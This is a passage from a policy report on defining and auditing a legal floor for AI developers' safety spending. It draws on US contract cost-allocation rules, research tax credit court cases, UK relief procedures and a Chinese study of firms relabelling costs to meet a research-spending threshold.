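The US government has long experience with shared costs because it reimburses many contractors for their costs and adds a fee. Under such a contract, a shipyard that builds both warships and commercial tankers has a reason to charge as much overhead as possible to the Navy. An AI developer close to the legal minimum for safety spending would have the same reason to charge overhead to safety.

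Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the federal government's general purchasing rules, a company can allocate a cost to a contract if it incurred the cost specifically for that contract. It can also allocate part of a cost that benefits both the contract and other work, if it can divide the cost in reasonable proportion to the benefits, and part of any cost that the business as a whole needs to operate. Maryland applies nearly the same test to its own contracts, as Trellis' *21.09.01.05. Allocable Costs* shows.

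Larger contractors must also follow the Cost Accounting Standards, which a lawyers' guide in the National Law Review calls "significantly more detailed (burdensome)". Under the standard on indirect costs, reproduced in GovCWiki's *CAS 418*, a company must write down how it distinguishes direct from indirect costs, keep each cost pool homogeneous, and divide the pool according to what causes the costs or who benefits from them. The consultancy Redstone GCI explains that a pool is homogeneous if every significant activity in it has a similar relationship to the allocation base. A pool that combined recruiting and chip repairs would fail this test, because recruiting costs depend on the number of staff and repair costs on the number of chips.

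The standards, contained in the federal regulation *Part 9904*, also require a company to treat all costs that have the same purpose and arise in like circumstances the same way, either as direct or as indirect. Otherwise it could charge some costs twice. Suppose the example developer spends $100 million a year on recruiters, including $20 million to hire safety researchers. It could charge the $20 million directly to safety, or pool the whole $100 million and charge safety 15 percent, which is $15 million. If it charged safety the $20 million directly plus 15 percent of the remaining $80 million, safety would bear $32 million, part of it for hiring other teams' engineers.

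Some costs look alike but have different purposes. In one of the regulation's examples, a contractor has ten firefighters who protect the whole plant, and a new contract needs three more to guard its flammable materials. The contractor may charge the three directly to the contract and also charge it a share of the ten, if its disclosed accounting practices treat the two groups as serving different purposes. An AI developer could similarly count as safety spending the cost of a secure computing cluster used only for biological-weapons evaluations, plus a share of the cost of ordinary computer security.

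Under the proviso, whether two costs have the same purpose depends largely on the Disclosure Statement, in which the contractor describes its practices in advance. The contractor therefore has considerable freedom to pick a convenient method at the start, but it can't change that method whenever the result is inconvenient. If it later wants a different base, it must amend the statement and apply the new base to all its contracts.

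The government has been cutting these rules back. In September 2026 the CAS Board, which writes the standards, raised the threshold for full coverage and for Disclosure Statements from $50 million to $100 million. The threshold for any coverage rose from $2.5 million to $35 million, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The board had already dropped four standards in August to bring the system closer to ordinary accounting principles, as BDO's *CAS Board Formally Rescinds Four Standards* reports. Those four covered matters such as depreciation and paid leave. The board kept the standards on dividing shared costs, which makes sense because ordinary accounting rules determine when a purchase becomes an expense but give much less guidance on which project to charge for it.

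### Three ways to divide the overhead

With interpretability and evaluations counted as safety, the example developer could divide its overhead by staff cost, by all direct cost or by compute.

| Allocation base | Safety's share of the base | Overhead charged to safety (million dollars) | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15% | 150 | 950 ÷ 10,000 = 9.5% |
| Direct cost | 800 ÷ 9,000 = 8.9% | 89 | 889 ÷ 10,000 = 8.9% |
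| Compute | 500 ÷ 7,000 = 7.1% | 71 | 871 ÷ 10,000 = 8.7% |

The company would prefer staff cost, but a contractor could hardly defend one base for everything, because overhead of this size is unlikely to be homogeneous. Suppose $400 million of it pays for running data centres and $600 million for offices, recruiters and lawyers. Dividing the data-centre pool by compute and the other pool by staff cost assigns $29 million and $90 million to safety, for a ratio of 9.2 percent. The standard on head-office expenses, reproduced in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), also requires companies to charge such expenses directly wherever practical and to keep the unexplained remainder small, so a single line of $1,000 million would not comply.

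None of these methods brings the company up to its 10 percent floor, but tampering with the base can. If the company left $500 million of capability staff out of the staff base, perhaps on the grounds that they are contractors, the safety team's share would rise to 300 ÷ 1,500, or 20 percent. Safety would then bear $200 million of overhead, and the ratio would be exactly 10 percent. The FAR forbids government contractors to remove items from a base in this way, which SamSearch's *FAR 31.203—Indirect costs* calls improper fragmentation. A safety law should include the same prohibition.

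Dividing overhead in proportion to direct cost gives the same ratio as leaving overhead out altogether, since 800 ÷ 9,000 is also 8.9 percent. A legislature could therefore exclude overhead from both the numerator and the denominator, and no one would have to allocate it. However, the legislature would then need to define overhead strictly. If the company reclassified $1,000 million of capability spending as shared, the ratio would become 800 ÷ 8,000, or 10 percent, and the company would meet its floor without doing any new safety work.

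### A training run with two purposes

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and makes a model both safer and more useful. A run for safety alone would have cost $40 million, and one for the product alone $90 million. The joint run saves $30 million, and methods for dividing a joint cost differ mainly in how they split that saving between safety and product.

The incremental method charges safety only what it adds to the cost of the product run, 100 − 90 = $10 million. The stand-alone method charges safety the full $40 million that a separate run would have cost, so the product gets the whole saving. A third method divides the bill in proportion to the two stand-alone costs, so safety is charged 40 ÷ 130 of it, or $30.8 million.

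Under the Shapley value, each purpose is charged the cost it adds when the purposes join the run one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Safety adds $40 million if it joins first and $10 million if it joins after the product, so its charge is $25 million. This splits the saving from sharing the run equally between the two.

Only the $100 million is an actual bill. The stand-alone costs are the company's estimates for runs that never took place. The table shows how safety's share changes if the company overstates the cost of a safety run as $60 million, or understates the cost of a product run as $80 million.

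| Method | Safety's share (million dollars) | With safety alone at 60 | With product alone at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 30.8 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Stand-alone cost | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The incremental method depends entirely on the estimated cost of a training run for the product alone. That estimate is probably easier to check than one for a run for safety alone, because the company is likely to have trained similar models without the safety material. There may never have been a run for safety alone, so an auditor would have little to compare that figure with.

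The methods also create different incentives. Combining the two purposes costs the company $10 million more than the product run alone. The stand-alone method gives it $40 million of credit, or four dollars for each extra dollar spent. The proportional method gives about three, the Shapley value two and a half, and the incremental method one. A generous method encourages engineers to build safety into the main training run, which may be the best place for it, but it also lets the company meet part of its floor with money it would have spent on the product anyway.

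Under the incremental method, a company at its floor gains nothing by combining the runs. It saves $30 million compared with two separate runs but loses $30 million of credit, which it has to replace with other safety spending. That may be a good result for the public, which gets the same safety training and $30 million of further work. The method's main defect is that it gives almost no credit for safety improvements that add little cost. If someone finds a way to teach refusals without lengthening the run, the company has no spending to report for it. Incremental cost still seems the best fit for a floor meant to bring about spending that would not otherwise happen, because it is the but-for test expressed in dollars.

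The same proportions, applied to the example developer's $1,200 million of RLHF, would credit safety with $120 million by incremental cost, $300 million by the Shapley value, $369 million in proportion to stand-alone cost and $480 million by stand-alone cost. Without any overhead, the company's ratio would be below the floor only under the incremental method, at 9.2 percent. The other three methods would give 11, 11.7 and 12.8 percent, respectively.

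Small choices can also combine to put a company over its floor. The company falls short if it adds only overhead to safety, or only RLHF at incremental cost. If it adds both, it passes, even with compute as the base for the overhead. Safety then accounts for $600 million of the $7,000 million spent on compute and bears $86 million of overhead, which brings the safety total to $1,006 million. An auditor could find each choice reasonable and still have doubts about the company, because it clears its floor by only $6 million.

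### When the same work fits two accounts

Contractors and the government have fought in court over what it means for research to be "required in the performance of a contract". Research that is required is a cost of that contract. A contractor's own research, which officials call independent research and development, goes into an overhead pool that all its customers share.

In the 1990s Newport News Shipbuilding designed double-hulled tankers for commercial buyers and charged design work to independent research, a pool of costs shared among its customers. The Navy was by far the yard's largest customer, so it bore most of those costs. The government sued under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against overcharging the government. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia held that a contract can require research even if it doesn't mention it, when the company could not deliver the ships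 without it. Northrop Grumman, which had bought the yard, paid $60 million to settle.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in ATK Thiokol v. United States in 2010. Thiokol had upgraded a rocket motor it was selling to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and hoped to sell the improved motor to others. It charged the development to independent research, and the government objected that Thiokol could not fulfill the Mitsubishi contract without that work. The court sided with Thiokol and ruled that a contract requires research only if it specifically calls for the research.

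Suppose a hospital signs a contract for an assistant that can't work acceptably without the $40 million model from the discussion of definitions, which flags doubtful answers. The Virginia court's reading would make the $40 million a cost of serving the hospital. The Federal Circuit's reading would treat it as the safety team's research unless the contract specifies the feature, and the company's lawyers can keep the feature out of the contract. A safety law should therefore classify such spending by what a product needs in practice, although this is harder to prove than the wording of a contract.

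Casper and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a developer does basic research on techniques and later uses them to build a model. They expect some ambiguity about which work belongs to a model, because a company's research projects are never completely isolated.

### Flat rates and the universities

A legislature that wants to avoid allocation bases could set a single percentage and let every company add that much overhead to its direct safety spending. The best-known evidence on this idea comes from American universities. When the federal government funds research, it pays the direct costs plus a percentage for buildings and administration, and it negotiates that percentage with each university.

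Around 1990 Stanford's overhead rate was 74 percent, so $100 of direct research cost brought in roughly another $74. Government auditors and a congressional committee found that the university's overhead pools included depreciation on a yacht and furnishings for the president's house. The government cut the rate to 55.5 percent, and Stanford's president resigned. Early estimates put the overcharge as high as $200 million, but the government settled in 1994 for $1.2 million and made no finding of fraud. The settlement was so much smaller largely because Navy officials had agreed in writing to Stanford's methods for dividing particular costs, and those methods accounted for far more of the disputed money than items like the yacht.

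In 1991 the government capped the administrative part of every university's overhead rate at 26 percent and continued to negotiate the part for buildings and equipment. A cap on overhead gives people a reason to reclassify overhead as direct costs. In 1993 the government told universities that they should normally treat clerical salaries as overhead, which closed one obvious way around the cap. The cap has lasted for more than three decades.

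In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, made a much blunter attempt by announcing a flat 15 percent rate for all overhead. The average rate was then about 27 or 28 percent, and some universities had rates above 60 percent. The agency expected to save more than $4 billion a year. States and universities sued, and a federal judge blocked the change. An appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2026, largely because Congress had forbidden the agency to depart from negotiated rates in this way. The cap never took lasting effect, so nobody knows how much research it would have ended.

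The universities' main objection was that laboratories have real electricity bills to pay. That objection is much weaker against a flat rate in a safety ratio, because the government isn't reimbursing anyone. A low rate only means that the company must spend a little more directly on safety. At 15 percent, the example developer could add $120 million to its $800 million and report 9.2 percent. At 25 percent, it could add $200 million and meet its floor exactly, so a generous rate could substantially reduce the direct safety spending a company needs to comply.

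A flat rate would also make companies easier to compare, and the few developers large enough to face such a law probably differ less in their administration than a medical school and a history department do. The law would still need a consistency rule, because at a 15 percent rate a company would gain $1.15 of credit for every dollar it reclassified from overhead to direct safety spending.

### People who split their time

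Government contractors usually have employees record their hours every day, and auditors may visit unannounced to ask people what they are working on. Auditors want to see all hours, including unpaid ones. Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works 60 hours in a week, 30 of them on safety, but records only the 40 hours in the contract. If those 40 include all 30 safety hours, the employer charges 75 percent of the salary to safety instead of 50 percent.

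Daily timesheets would be unpopular with AI researchers and may be unnecessary. Under federal grant rules, universities don't have to measure precisely how a professor's week divides among teaching, research and administration, because the three overlap. Their records must still reflect the work people actually did, and a budget drawn up beforehand is not enough on its own to support salary charges. A developer could ask its staff each month for rough percentages and have managers check them against projects.

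Rough estimates of staff time would have little effect on the example developer's ratio. The people who work on RLHF cost $200 million a year, so overstating their safety time by 10 percentage points adds $20 million to safety spending, or 0.2 points to the ratio. The same error in dividing RLHF's compute adds $100 million, or a full point. A company shouldn't use staff time to divide the computing bill, because any error in the staff estimate would then also apply to a cost five times as large.

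### Compute planned as one pool

According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, the company plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is awkward for a safety ratio, because the numerator consists of individual workloads, though it may be a sensible way to run a company whose needs change from week to week.

Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns workloads to four families of chip at several cloud providers and helps keep costs down. The price of the chip a safety experiment uses therefore depends on how the software assigns work and what else is running that day, and has little to do with safety. This is a good reason to charge every job the pool's average price.

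Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours, measured in hours of a standard chip. It pays $2 an hour for 60 million of them and $5 an hour for the other 40 million, or $320 million in all. If safety research used 5 million hours, the company should charge $16 million to safety, at the average price of $3.20 an hour. If the company could choose which chips to assign to safety, it could report anything from $10 million to $25 million for the same research.

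The average price is a weaker measure of safety spending when a company has spare capacity. A company might buy enough chips for its customers' busiest hours and let safety researchers use them at night. The research then adds little more than the cost of electricity, but it earns credit at the full average price, so the company could meet much of its required safety spending with otherwise idle chips. This matters less where chips are as scarce as they have been at Anthropic, because other work could have used the hours given to safety.

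A company that plans its compute as a pool can still divide the bill afterwards. Anthropic already makes one such division in its accounts, which separate the cost of serving paying customers from other costs. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. A company should therefore divide the bill by current use rather than last year's percentages. Anthropic's accounts do not separate the cost of safety research from that of capability research, free users or the company's own use of its models.

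## Proving what the money was for: evidence from research tax credit audits

A company whose accounts do not separate safety research from other research has to prove the split some other way. Businesses that claim research tax credits have had a similar problem for decades. They get money if their technical work fits a legal definition, they hold nearly all the records, and they usually know more about the work than the official who checks the claim. A safety ratio would put AI developers and their regulator in much the same position.

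The main US credit, set out in section 41 of the tax code (*Credit for increasing research activities*), is worth 20 percent of a company's qualified research spending above a base amount. The base depends on the company's receipts in the previous four years and is never less than half of the current year's research spending, so under this method the credit can't exceed 10 percent of that spending.

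### Four tests and a fallback

The rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, look separately at each "business component", meaning a product, process, program, technique, formula or invention that the company sells or uses. The research behind it must pass four tests:

1. The company faced uncertainty. The information it had did not establish whether it could make or improve the thing, how to do so, or what the right design was.
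2. The work relied on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company meant to use the results in a new or improved business component.
4. Substantially all of the work formed part of a process of experimentation, aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Most disputes concern the fourth test, which requires experimentation. A company has to identify what it doesn't know and one or more possible solutions, then evaluate them by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The regulation gives two examples of companies that write software to spread requests across their servers. One company's work fails the test because it picks a standard method without testing any alternative. The other's passes because it finds that existing methods can't cope with its traffic, then designs and tests several new ones.

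"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent, by cost or another reasonable measure that the company applies consistently. Once a project reaches 80 percent, the remainder can also count if it addresses uncertainty and no exclusion applies. The exclusions are work on a product that is already fit for sale, adaptation for a single customer, copying, routine quality control, research abroad and the social sciences. Changes of style or taste don't count either.

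If a project fails the tests as a whole, the "shrinking-back" rule applies them to its most significant part, then to smaller and smaller parts, until one passes or nothing smaller is left. If a redesigned motorcycle engine fails, its new carburettor may still qualify.

A safety law could use this fallback. RLHF would fail as a whole, but the expert grading of refusals could still pass. Adopting the 80 percent rule would be a mistake, because it would count a project that is 80 percent safety work as entirely safety. The example developer could fold $200 million of capability research into its $800 million of safety projects and report all $1,000 million as safety spending. Its 10 percent floor would in effect be 8 percent.

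The regulation also sets a fixed rate for software that serves both a company's own administration and outsiders such as customers, where the company can't separate the two. If outsiders will account for at least 10 percent of its use, the company may count 25 percent of the research spending on the part it can't divide. A 25 percent rate applied to the example developer's $1,200 million of RLHF would add $300 million and raise the ratio to 11 percent, while a 10 percent rate would leave it at 9.2 percent. A fixed rate avoids a great deal of argument, but the choice of rate also determines which developers comply.

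### The British definition

In Britain, relief depends on seeking an advance in science or technology. In *Expectations of claimants (part 2)*, the UK tax authority, HMRC, tells companies to have a "competent professional" identify the projects that sought such an advance, state their field and name the exact uncertainties. HMRC describes this person as suitably qualified or experienced in the field and usually directly involved in the project.

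The British rules require an advance for the field as a whole, not just for the company. Under the American rules, research need not go beyond what skilled professionals already know. A developer that repeated a published safety experiment on its own new model might therefore pass the American test and fail the British one. The American test probably suits safety work better, since a method that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's, but it also gives a company more room to inflate its figures by repeating experiments.

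Neither the American nor the British tax definition of research would separate safety from capability, and nor would the statisticians' criteria. The American list of acceptable purposes includes both reliability and performance. The accountants' institute ICAEW says British claimants should describe the advance and the uncertainties, not just the commercial aim. A project to make a model much better at writing code could qualify in both countries. The tax cases are useful mainly as evidence of how companies prove what work they did.

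### What persuaded the courts

The claimant normally bears the burden of proof in a US dispute over research tax credits. That burden decided *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner* (2019), a U.S. Tax Court case about roughly $239,000 of credits that a flour company had claimed over two years. Siemer's accountants had written studies based on interviews and company documents, but many of the documents had no date or known author. Only one witness had taken part in the projects. Siemer lost on every project, even though the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), called no expert to contradict him.

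Siemer could describe the steps it had taken but could not show a methodical plan for testing and refining hypotheses. Some of its claims of uncertainty were weak. It said it had needed to find out whether a milling machine could run faster than 3,600 rotations per minute, although the manufacturer's data already included wheat tests at up to 4,500. But the judge rejected the IRS's argument that a company without engineers could not have relied on engineering.

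The law firm Miller Canfield says such a heavy burden is arguably at odds with Congress's wish to encourage research. But Congress also wanted a narrow credit, and in 1986 it added the experimentation requirement to tighten the definition of qualified research, according to the IRS.

A company with better records won most of its case in *Suder, Eric G., et al. v. Comm* (2014), also from the U.S. Tax Court. Estech Systems made office telephone systems, and its owners claimed credits for 76 projects. The two sides agreed to examine a sample of 12. The company had specifications, circuit diagrams, test data and a searchable database of bug reports for these projects. Its engineers had produced most of these records in the course of their work. The judge accepted 11 of the 12 projects, rejected one that only changed the colours, fonts and buttons on a screen, and then applied the eleven-twelfths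 ratio to all 76.

The IRS brought an expert this time, with a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT. He called many of the projects routine, but he had not compared any circuit boards or lines of code with a competitor's. He testified that he had used his knowledge of English to sort the projects into routine and non-routine. The judge gave his opinion little weight.

#### Estimates of time

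Estech based its costs on estimates. Harvey Wende, who led product development, made a spreadsheet for each year with the percentage of time each employee had spent on research. He started from the previous year's figures and asked supervisors about people he didn't know well. He later testified for four days about what the employees did and how he had arrived at their percentages, and the judge accepted all of the percentages.

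Estech's founder worked 20 to 30 hours a week and earned between $8.7 million and $11 million a year, about two thirds of the research wages claimed. The court agreed that he spent 75 percent of his time on research but cut the pay that could count toward the credit to roughly $2.5 million a year. A safety law would need a similar limit on pay, or a developer could raise its ratio by giving a founder a safety title and charging a huge share award to the safety team.

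Estimates were much less successful in the Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), an appeal by the owner of a shipyard that had built 11 vessels unlike any it had built before. A technician there estimated that production workers on a new tanker had spent 87 percent of their time on items that differed from those on an earlier ship. The judges said that the legal test is how much of the *activity* was experimentation, and that building something new is not the same as experimenting.

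The company had also claimed $609,276 in wages for managers, engineers and draftsmen without dividing them among the ships. Witnesses supported the percentages only by calling them fair or reasonable. The lead engineer's figure was 60 percent, though he also managed payroll, dealt with clients and prepared bids. The judges wrote that the law did not allow them to accept such claims on faith.

These results are consistent because a court may estimate how much a company spent on research only after the company has proved that it did the research. Estech's engineering records had proved this, so Wende's percentages were needed only to estimate the amount, whereas the shipyard was using its percentages to prove both the research and the amount.

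Smaller cases fit the same pattern. In Fudim, a 1994 case that The Tax Adviser describes, a couple had no time records, but publications and patents supported their estimates. The court removed their daughter's time because no document from the period supported it. Two executives lost before the Fifth Circuit because the trial judge had not believed their witnesses. In Moore, a 2024 appeal published by FindLaw, the claimant could not estimate what fraction of his research was experimentation. That December, the U.S. Tax Court (2024) rejected all three projects it examined at Phoenix Design Group and upheld penalties.

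#### Whole ships and ordinary production

The shipyard also lost because it claimed whole vessels. The judges thought the work on a tanker's stern notch and towing bridle, which had gone through several designs, might well have qualified. But the company's records did not separate those parts, so nobody could apply the fallback rule. An AI developer that reported "alignment research, $300 million" as one item would run the same risk.

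The Seventh Circuit was more generous than the trial court on one point. The trial court had refused to count building a prototype as experimentation, but the appeal judges held that it can count if the company uses the prototype to test alternatives. Otherwise, a more expensive prototype would make a project less likely to qualify. For the same reason, when safety researchers train a model only to study how it goes wrong, as they sometimes do, the computing used to train it should count.

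Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran experiments during ordinary production and claimed the research tax credit for the raw materials used in that production. The Tax Court in 2009 and an appeals court in 2012 accepted some of the work as research but refused credit for materials the company would have used anyway. In effect, the courts used the incremental method of dividing a joint cost.

### New claim forms

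Both countries now want companies to describe individual projects when they claim, partly because of error and fraud found in earlier claims. The American form has a new Section G for reporting spending by business component. According to the accounting firm Eide Bailly, a company must list the components that make up 80 percent of its research spending, up to 50 components, and divide the wages for each among direct research, supervision and support. Small claimants are exempt.

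The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) make Section G optional for tax years that began before 2026 and compulsory after that. The IRS first meant to require it for 2025 but announced a delay in October of that year, as the accounting firm Grant Thornton reports, and issued the final instructions in early February 2026. Most companies will file their first compulsory version in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it exposes bad claims.

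British companies claiming research tax relief must send an additional information form no later than the day they file their tax return, HMRC says. According to the accountants' body ACCA, a company with many projects must describe at least three, and enough to cover at least half of the spending it claims. If that would take more than ten projects, it describes the ten largest.

These cut-offs save paperwork, but they would be too loose to enforce a spending floor. Suppose the example developer reported $1,000 million of safety spending and described projects covering 80 percent of it. The other $200 million, which equals the company's shortfall, would have no description. A developer near its floor should have to describe every project above some small amount.

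### Asking in advance

A company planning an expensive project that may not qualify would like to know beforehand whether it will. Britain has offered advance assurance on research claims for years, but few companies use it. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) summarises 110 responses to a consultation on why. Only small and medium-sized companies claiming for the first time could apply, decisions took too long, and some companies suspected that applying would just give officials an early chance to reject their claims. Many respondents also thought that caseworkers lacked the expertise to judge technical work. HMRC has since set up a panel of six outside experts, in fields that include AI, but they advise on guidance and do not assess individual claims.

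A twelve-month pilot of a narrower service began on 18 May 2026, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. Under HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*, a company can make two applications, each about one project and one question, such as whether the project meets the definition of research. It must give the details of a competent professional and a senior officer. HMRC aims to answer within 40 days. A company can't appeal against a refusal, but it can still make the claim.

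The pilot excludes large companies, the ones a safety floor would cover, although they may have the most use for advance rulings. In the consultation, larger businesses said a ruling before work begins would help them plan and budget, while many small ones expected their projects to change too much for it to be useful. For an AI developer near its floor, a ruling on one $200 million project could determine whether the company complies. The regulator would need staff able to judge the project within weeks, and the ruling should lapse if the work changed.

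The American regulation allows the IRS and a company to agree in advance on which records the company will keep. A safety regulator could make such agreements much sooner than it could rule on individual projects.

### What a safety regulator could borrow

The first thing to copy is the preference for records that people make while they work. Before starting a large project, a team could write a dated page on what it does not know, which approaches it will compare and what result would make a model safer. Later entries would record what it found and why it changed its plan. Estech's bug reports probably persuaded the judge because its engineers needed them to build telephones. Likewise, a research plan that a team used, with colleagues' objections in the margin, is better evidence than a report a consultant writes after the year ends.

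Developers should make claims project by project, each with a named technical lead who can answer questions about it. Wende could vouch for a company of about 125 people, but no one could do that at a developer that spends $2 billion a year on staff, so the law would need more than a signature from the head of safety. The leads would still be employees with an interest in the answer, so an inspector should also talk to other members of the team.

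Sampling would keep the work manageable, but the Suder method is too coarse for a company near its floor because the court counted projects and ignored their size. If a developer reported exactly 10 percent and one project in a sample of 12 failed, the same arithmetic would cut its ratio to 9.2 percent, however small the failed project was. An inspector should examine all the largest projects and sample the rest in proportion to their cost.

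The research tax credit can cover payments for the use of other people's computers, under conditions in the U.S. Code. AI developers that claim the credit will describe their projects to the IRS, and a safety regulator could ask to see those descriptions. If a company told the IRS that a project would improve its chatbot's performance and told the regulator that the same project was for safety, both statements might be true, but an inspector would have good reason to ask about the difference.

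### A credit is optional

A company with poor records can choose not to claim a tax credit. If it claims and loses, it mainly loses the credit, though it sometimes also pays penalties. A spending floor applies to every developer the law covers, so one that did the safety research but kept poor records could end up in breach.

This weakens the case for putting the whole burden of proof on the company. Courts put it on credit claimants partly because a credit is a matter of "legislative grace", a favour that Congress did not have to grant. That reason does not apply to a legal duty. Even in Siemer's case, the IRS bore the burden of proof for the penalties it had added after the dispute began. A safety law could make the company prove its spending, with any unproven amount added to the next year's requirement, but impose a fine only if the regulator proved that the company had misreported on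 purpose.

A developer also has more reason to overclaim under a floor than under a tax credit. If the example developer overstated its qualifying research by $200 million, a 20 percent credit would bring it at most $40 million. Overstating its safety spending by the same amount would let it keep $200 million in other work. Once it has met the floor, though, extra safety spending earns it nothing, while extra qualifying research would still earn a credit.

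Tax disputes can also take too long. In February 2026 the U.S. Tax Court (2026) issued an opinion on broiler chicken research that a company had reported for 2012 to 2014. An AI developer will replace its models many times in a dozen years, so a ruling that it spent too little on the safety of the first ones would come too late to protect anyone.

### A tax credit for AI safety

A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by subsidizing safety work instead of requiring it. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page 2025 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a 25 percent tax credit. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than it did the year before, publish its findings, redacted where security requires, and maintain a published policy for managing the risks of more powerful models. The credit would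 expire after ten years.

ARI defines eligible work with a list of eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. It describes each area briefly but gives no test for work with more than one purpose. "Safety" covers fail-safe mechanisms and robustness, which was also on the scientists' list. "Alignment" covers making AI systems fit human values, so a company could argue that all of its RLHF qualifies. Research on effective interaction between people and AI would include much ordinary product design. The Treasury and the IRS would set the detailed definitions, perhaps after consulting other agencies, and would have to do most of the work of separating safety from other work.

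The proposal also does not specify whether the 25 percent credit applies to all eligible spending or only to the increase. If the example developer raised its safety spending from $800 million to $1,000 million, the credit would be $250 million on the first reading and $50 million on the second. The second is much cheaper for the public, but companies could exploit it if the increase were measured only against the previous year. A developer that spent $800 million every year would get nothing, while one that alternated between $600 million and $1,000 million would spend the same on average and collect $100 million every second year.

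The company would gain even more by relabelling existing work. If it began to count its $1,200 million of RLHF as alignment research, its reported spending would rise from $800 million to $2,000 million, and it would earn $300 million for work it was already doing. The existing research credit guards against this by requiring companies to calculate their past research spending on the same basis as the current year's, but ARI's outline has no such rule.

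## Relabelling: what it is and how much of it has been found

Relabelling means reporting unchanged work under a category that counts towards the safety spending floor, as when a company starts calling its RLHF "alignment research".

The example developer has a good reason to relabel capability work as safety work. It spends $800 million on safety, counting interpretability and evaluations, and needs to spend $1,000 million. The $200 million shortfall is only 2.9 percent of the $7,000 million it spends on capability work. If the company moves that money to safety, its capability researchers lose $200 million worth of chips and staff. If it adds new safety spending instead, it needs $222 million, because the addition also raises the total used to calculate the requirement. Relabelling requires some paperwork and carries a risk of detection.

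The crudest method is to rename a whole project, so that an effort to build a better coding model becomes research on reliable software. A more careful company could declare that 2.9 percent of every capability project was safety testing, so that no single entry would look odd. It could also charge more of its shared costs to the safety team. Or managers could write next year's proposals in safety terms and then do the work they had planned anyway. That may be the hardest method to catch, because the paperwork predates the work.

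Relabelling isn't always illegal. If the legal definition of safety spending includes RLHF, a company that reclassifies its RLHF spending as safety has complied with the law, and the definition is at fault.

### Error, real shifts and useless work

Three other things can produce the same reported ratio.

| How the company finds its $200 million | Does the work change? | Is the label correct? | Does safety work increase? |
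|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | No | Usually not | No |
| Honest error | No | No | No |
| A real shift of resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worthless spending | Yes | Yes | Only on paper |

An honest error differs from deliberate relabelling only in what the company knew. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes an invented case in which an adviser persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in tax relief and gives £1,600 of it to the adviser, but a year later it has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. The owner may well have believed the claim, while the adviser is harder to excuse. An AI company could have a similar split between the researchers who do the work and the people who prepare its report.

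In a real shift, capability researchers stop what they were doing and start on interpretability. With worthless spending, the company also does different work, but the new work is useless. For example, it could spend $200 million of computing on rerunning old safety tests on every minor version of its models. This would be correctly labelled as safety spending, so better policing of relabelling could push a reluctant company towards it.

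### Chinese firms at the threshold

The most detailed measurement of relabelling comes from a study of a Chinese tax rule that works much like a spending floor. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the InnoCom programme, which lowers a firm's income tax rate to 15 percent once its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. Before 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every firm, and the ordinary tax rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33 percent. In 2008 a reform set the ordinary rate at 25 percent and made the threshold depend on the firm's size.

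| Annual sales (million yuan) | Research share needed | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The reward for crossing the line could be very large. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million, and research at 2.9 percent of sales could reach 3 percent by spending another 0.3 million yuan on research, and would save about 3 million yuan a year in tax. Firms also had to employ enough graduates and research staff, earn most of their sales from high-tech products, and pass a special audit, and these requirements kept many of them out.

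Chen and colleagues used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms bunched at research shares of 3, 4 and 6 percent, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. If the tax cut had no influence, the number of firms should change smoothly as the research share rises. Large foreign-owned firms provide a further check, because they already paid low rates before 2008. They showed no clear bunching then, but began to bunch at 3 percent after the reform removed those rates.

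The economists estimated how much extra research firms reported by fitting a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold, then using it to work out what the firms nearer the threshold would have looked like without the tax cut. The third column of the table gives the average rise among firms in the affected range.

Bunching alone doesn't prove relabelling, since a firm just below the threshold might do a little more research to reach it. But Chinese accounting rules make a further test possible, because they put research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm could rename some of its office costs as research without changing its total administrative expenses. If many firms did so, their other administrative costs should drop suddenly where research spending reaches the threshold.

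They did, in all three size groups. Among large firms the drop was equal to about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The economists found no such drop when they tested each group against the other groups' thresholds. Sales did not dip at the same point, so firms do not seem to have raised their ratios by understating sales. Costs outside the administrative category did not change either. Firms would also have had trouble inventing expenses, because the tax office holds invoice records from their suppliers. According to a column about the study on VoxEU, an economics site, financial controllers at large Chinese firms confirmed in interviews that administrative costs were the most likely source of relabelling.

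#### How much of the research was real?

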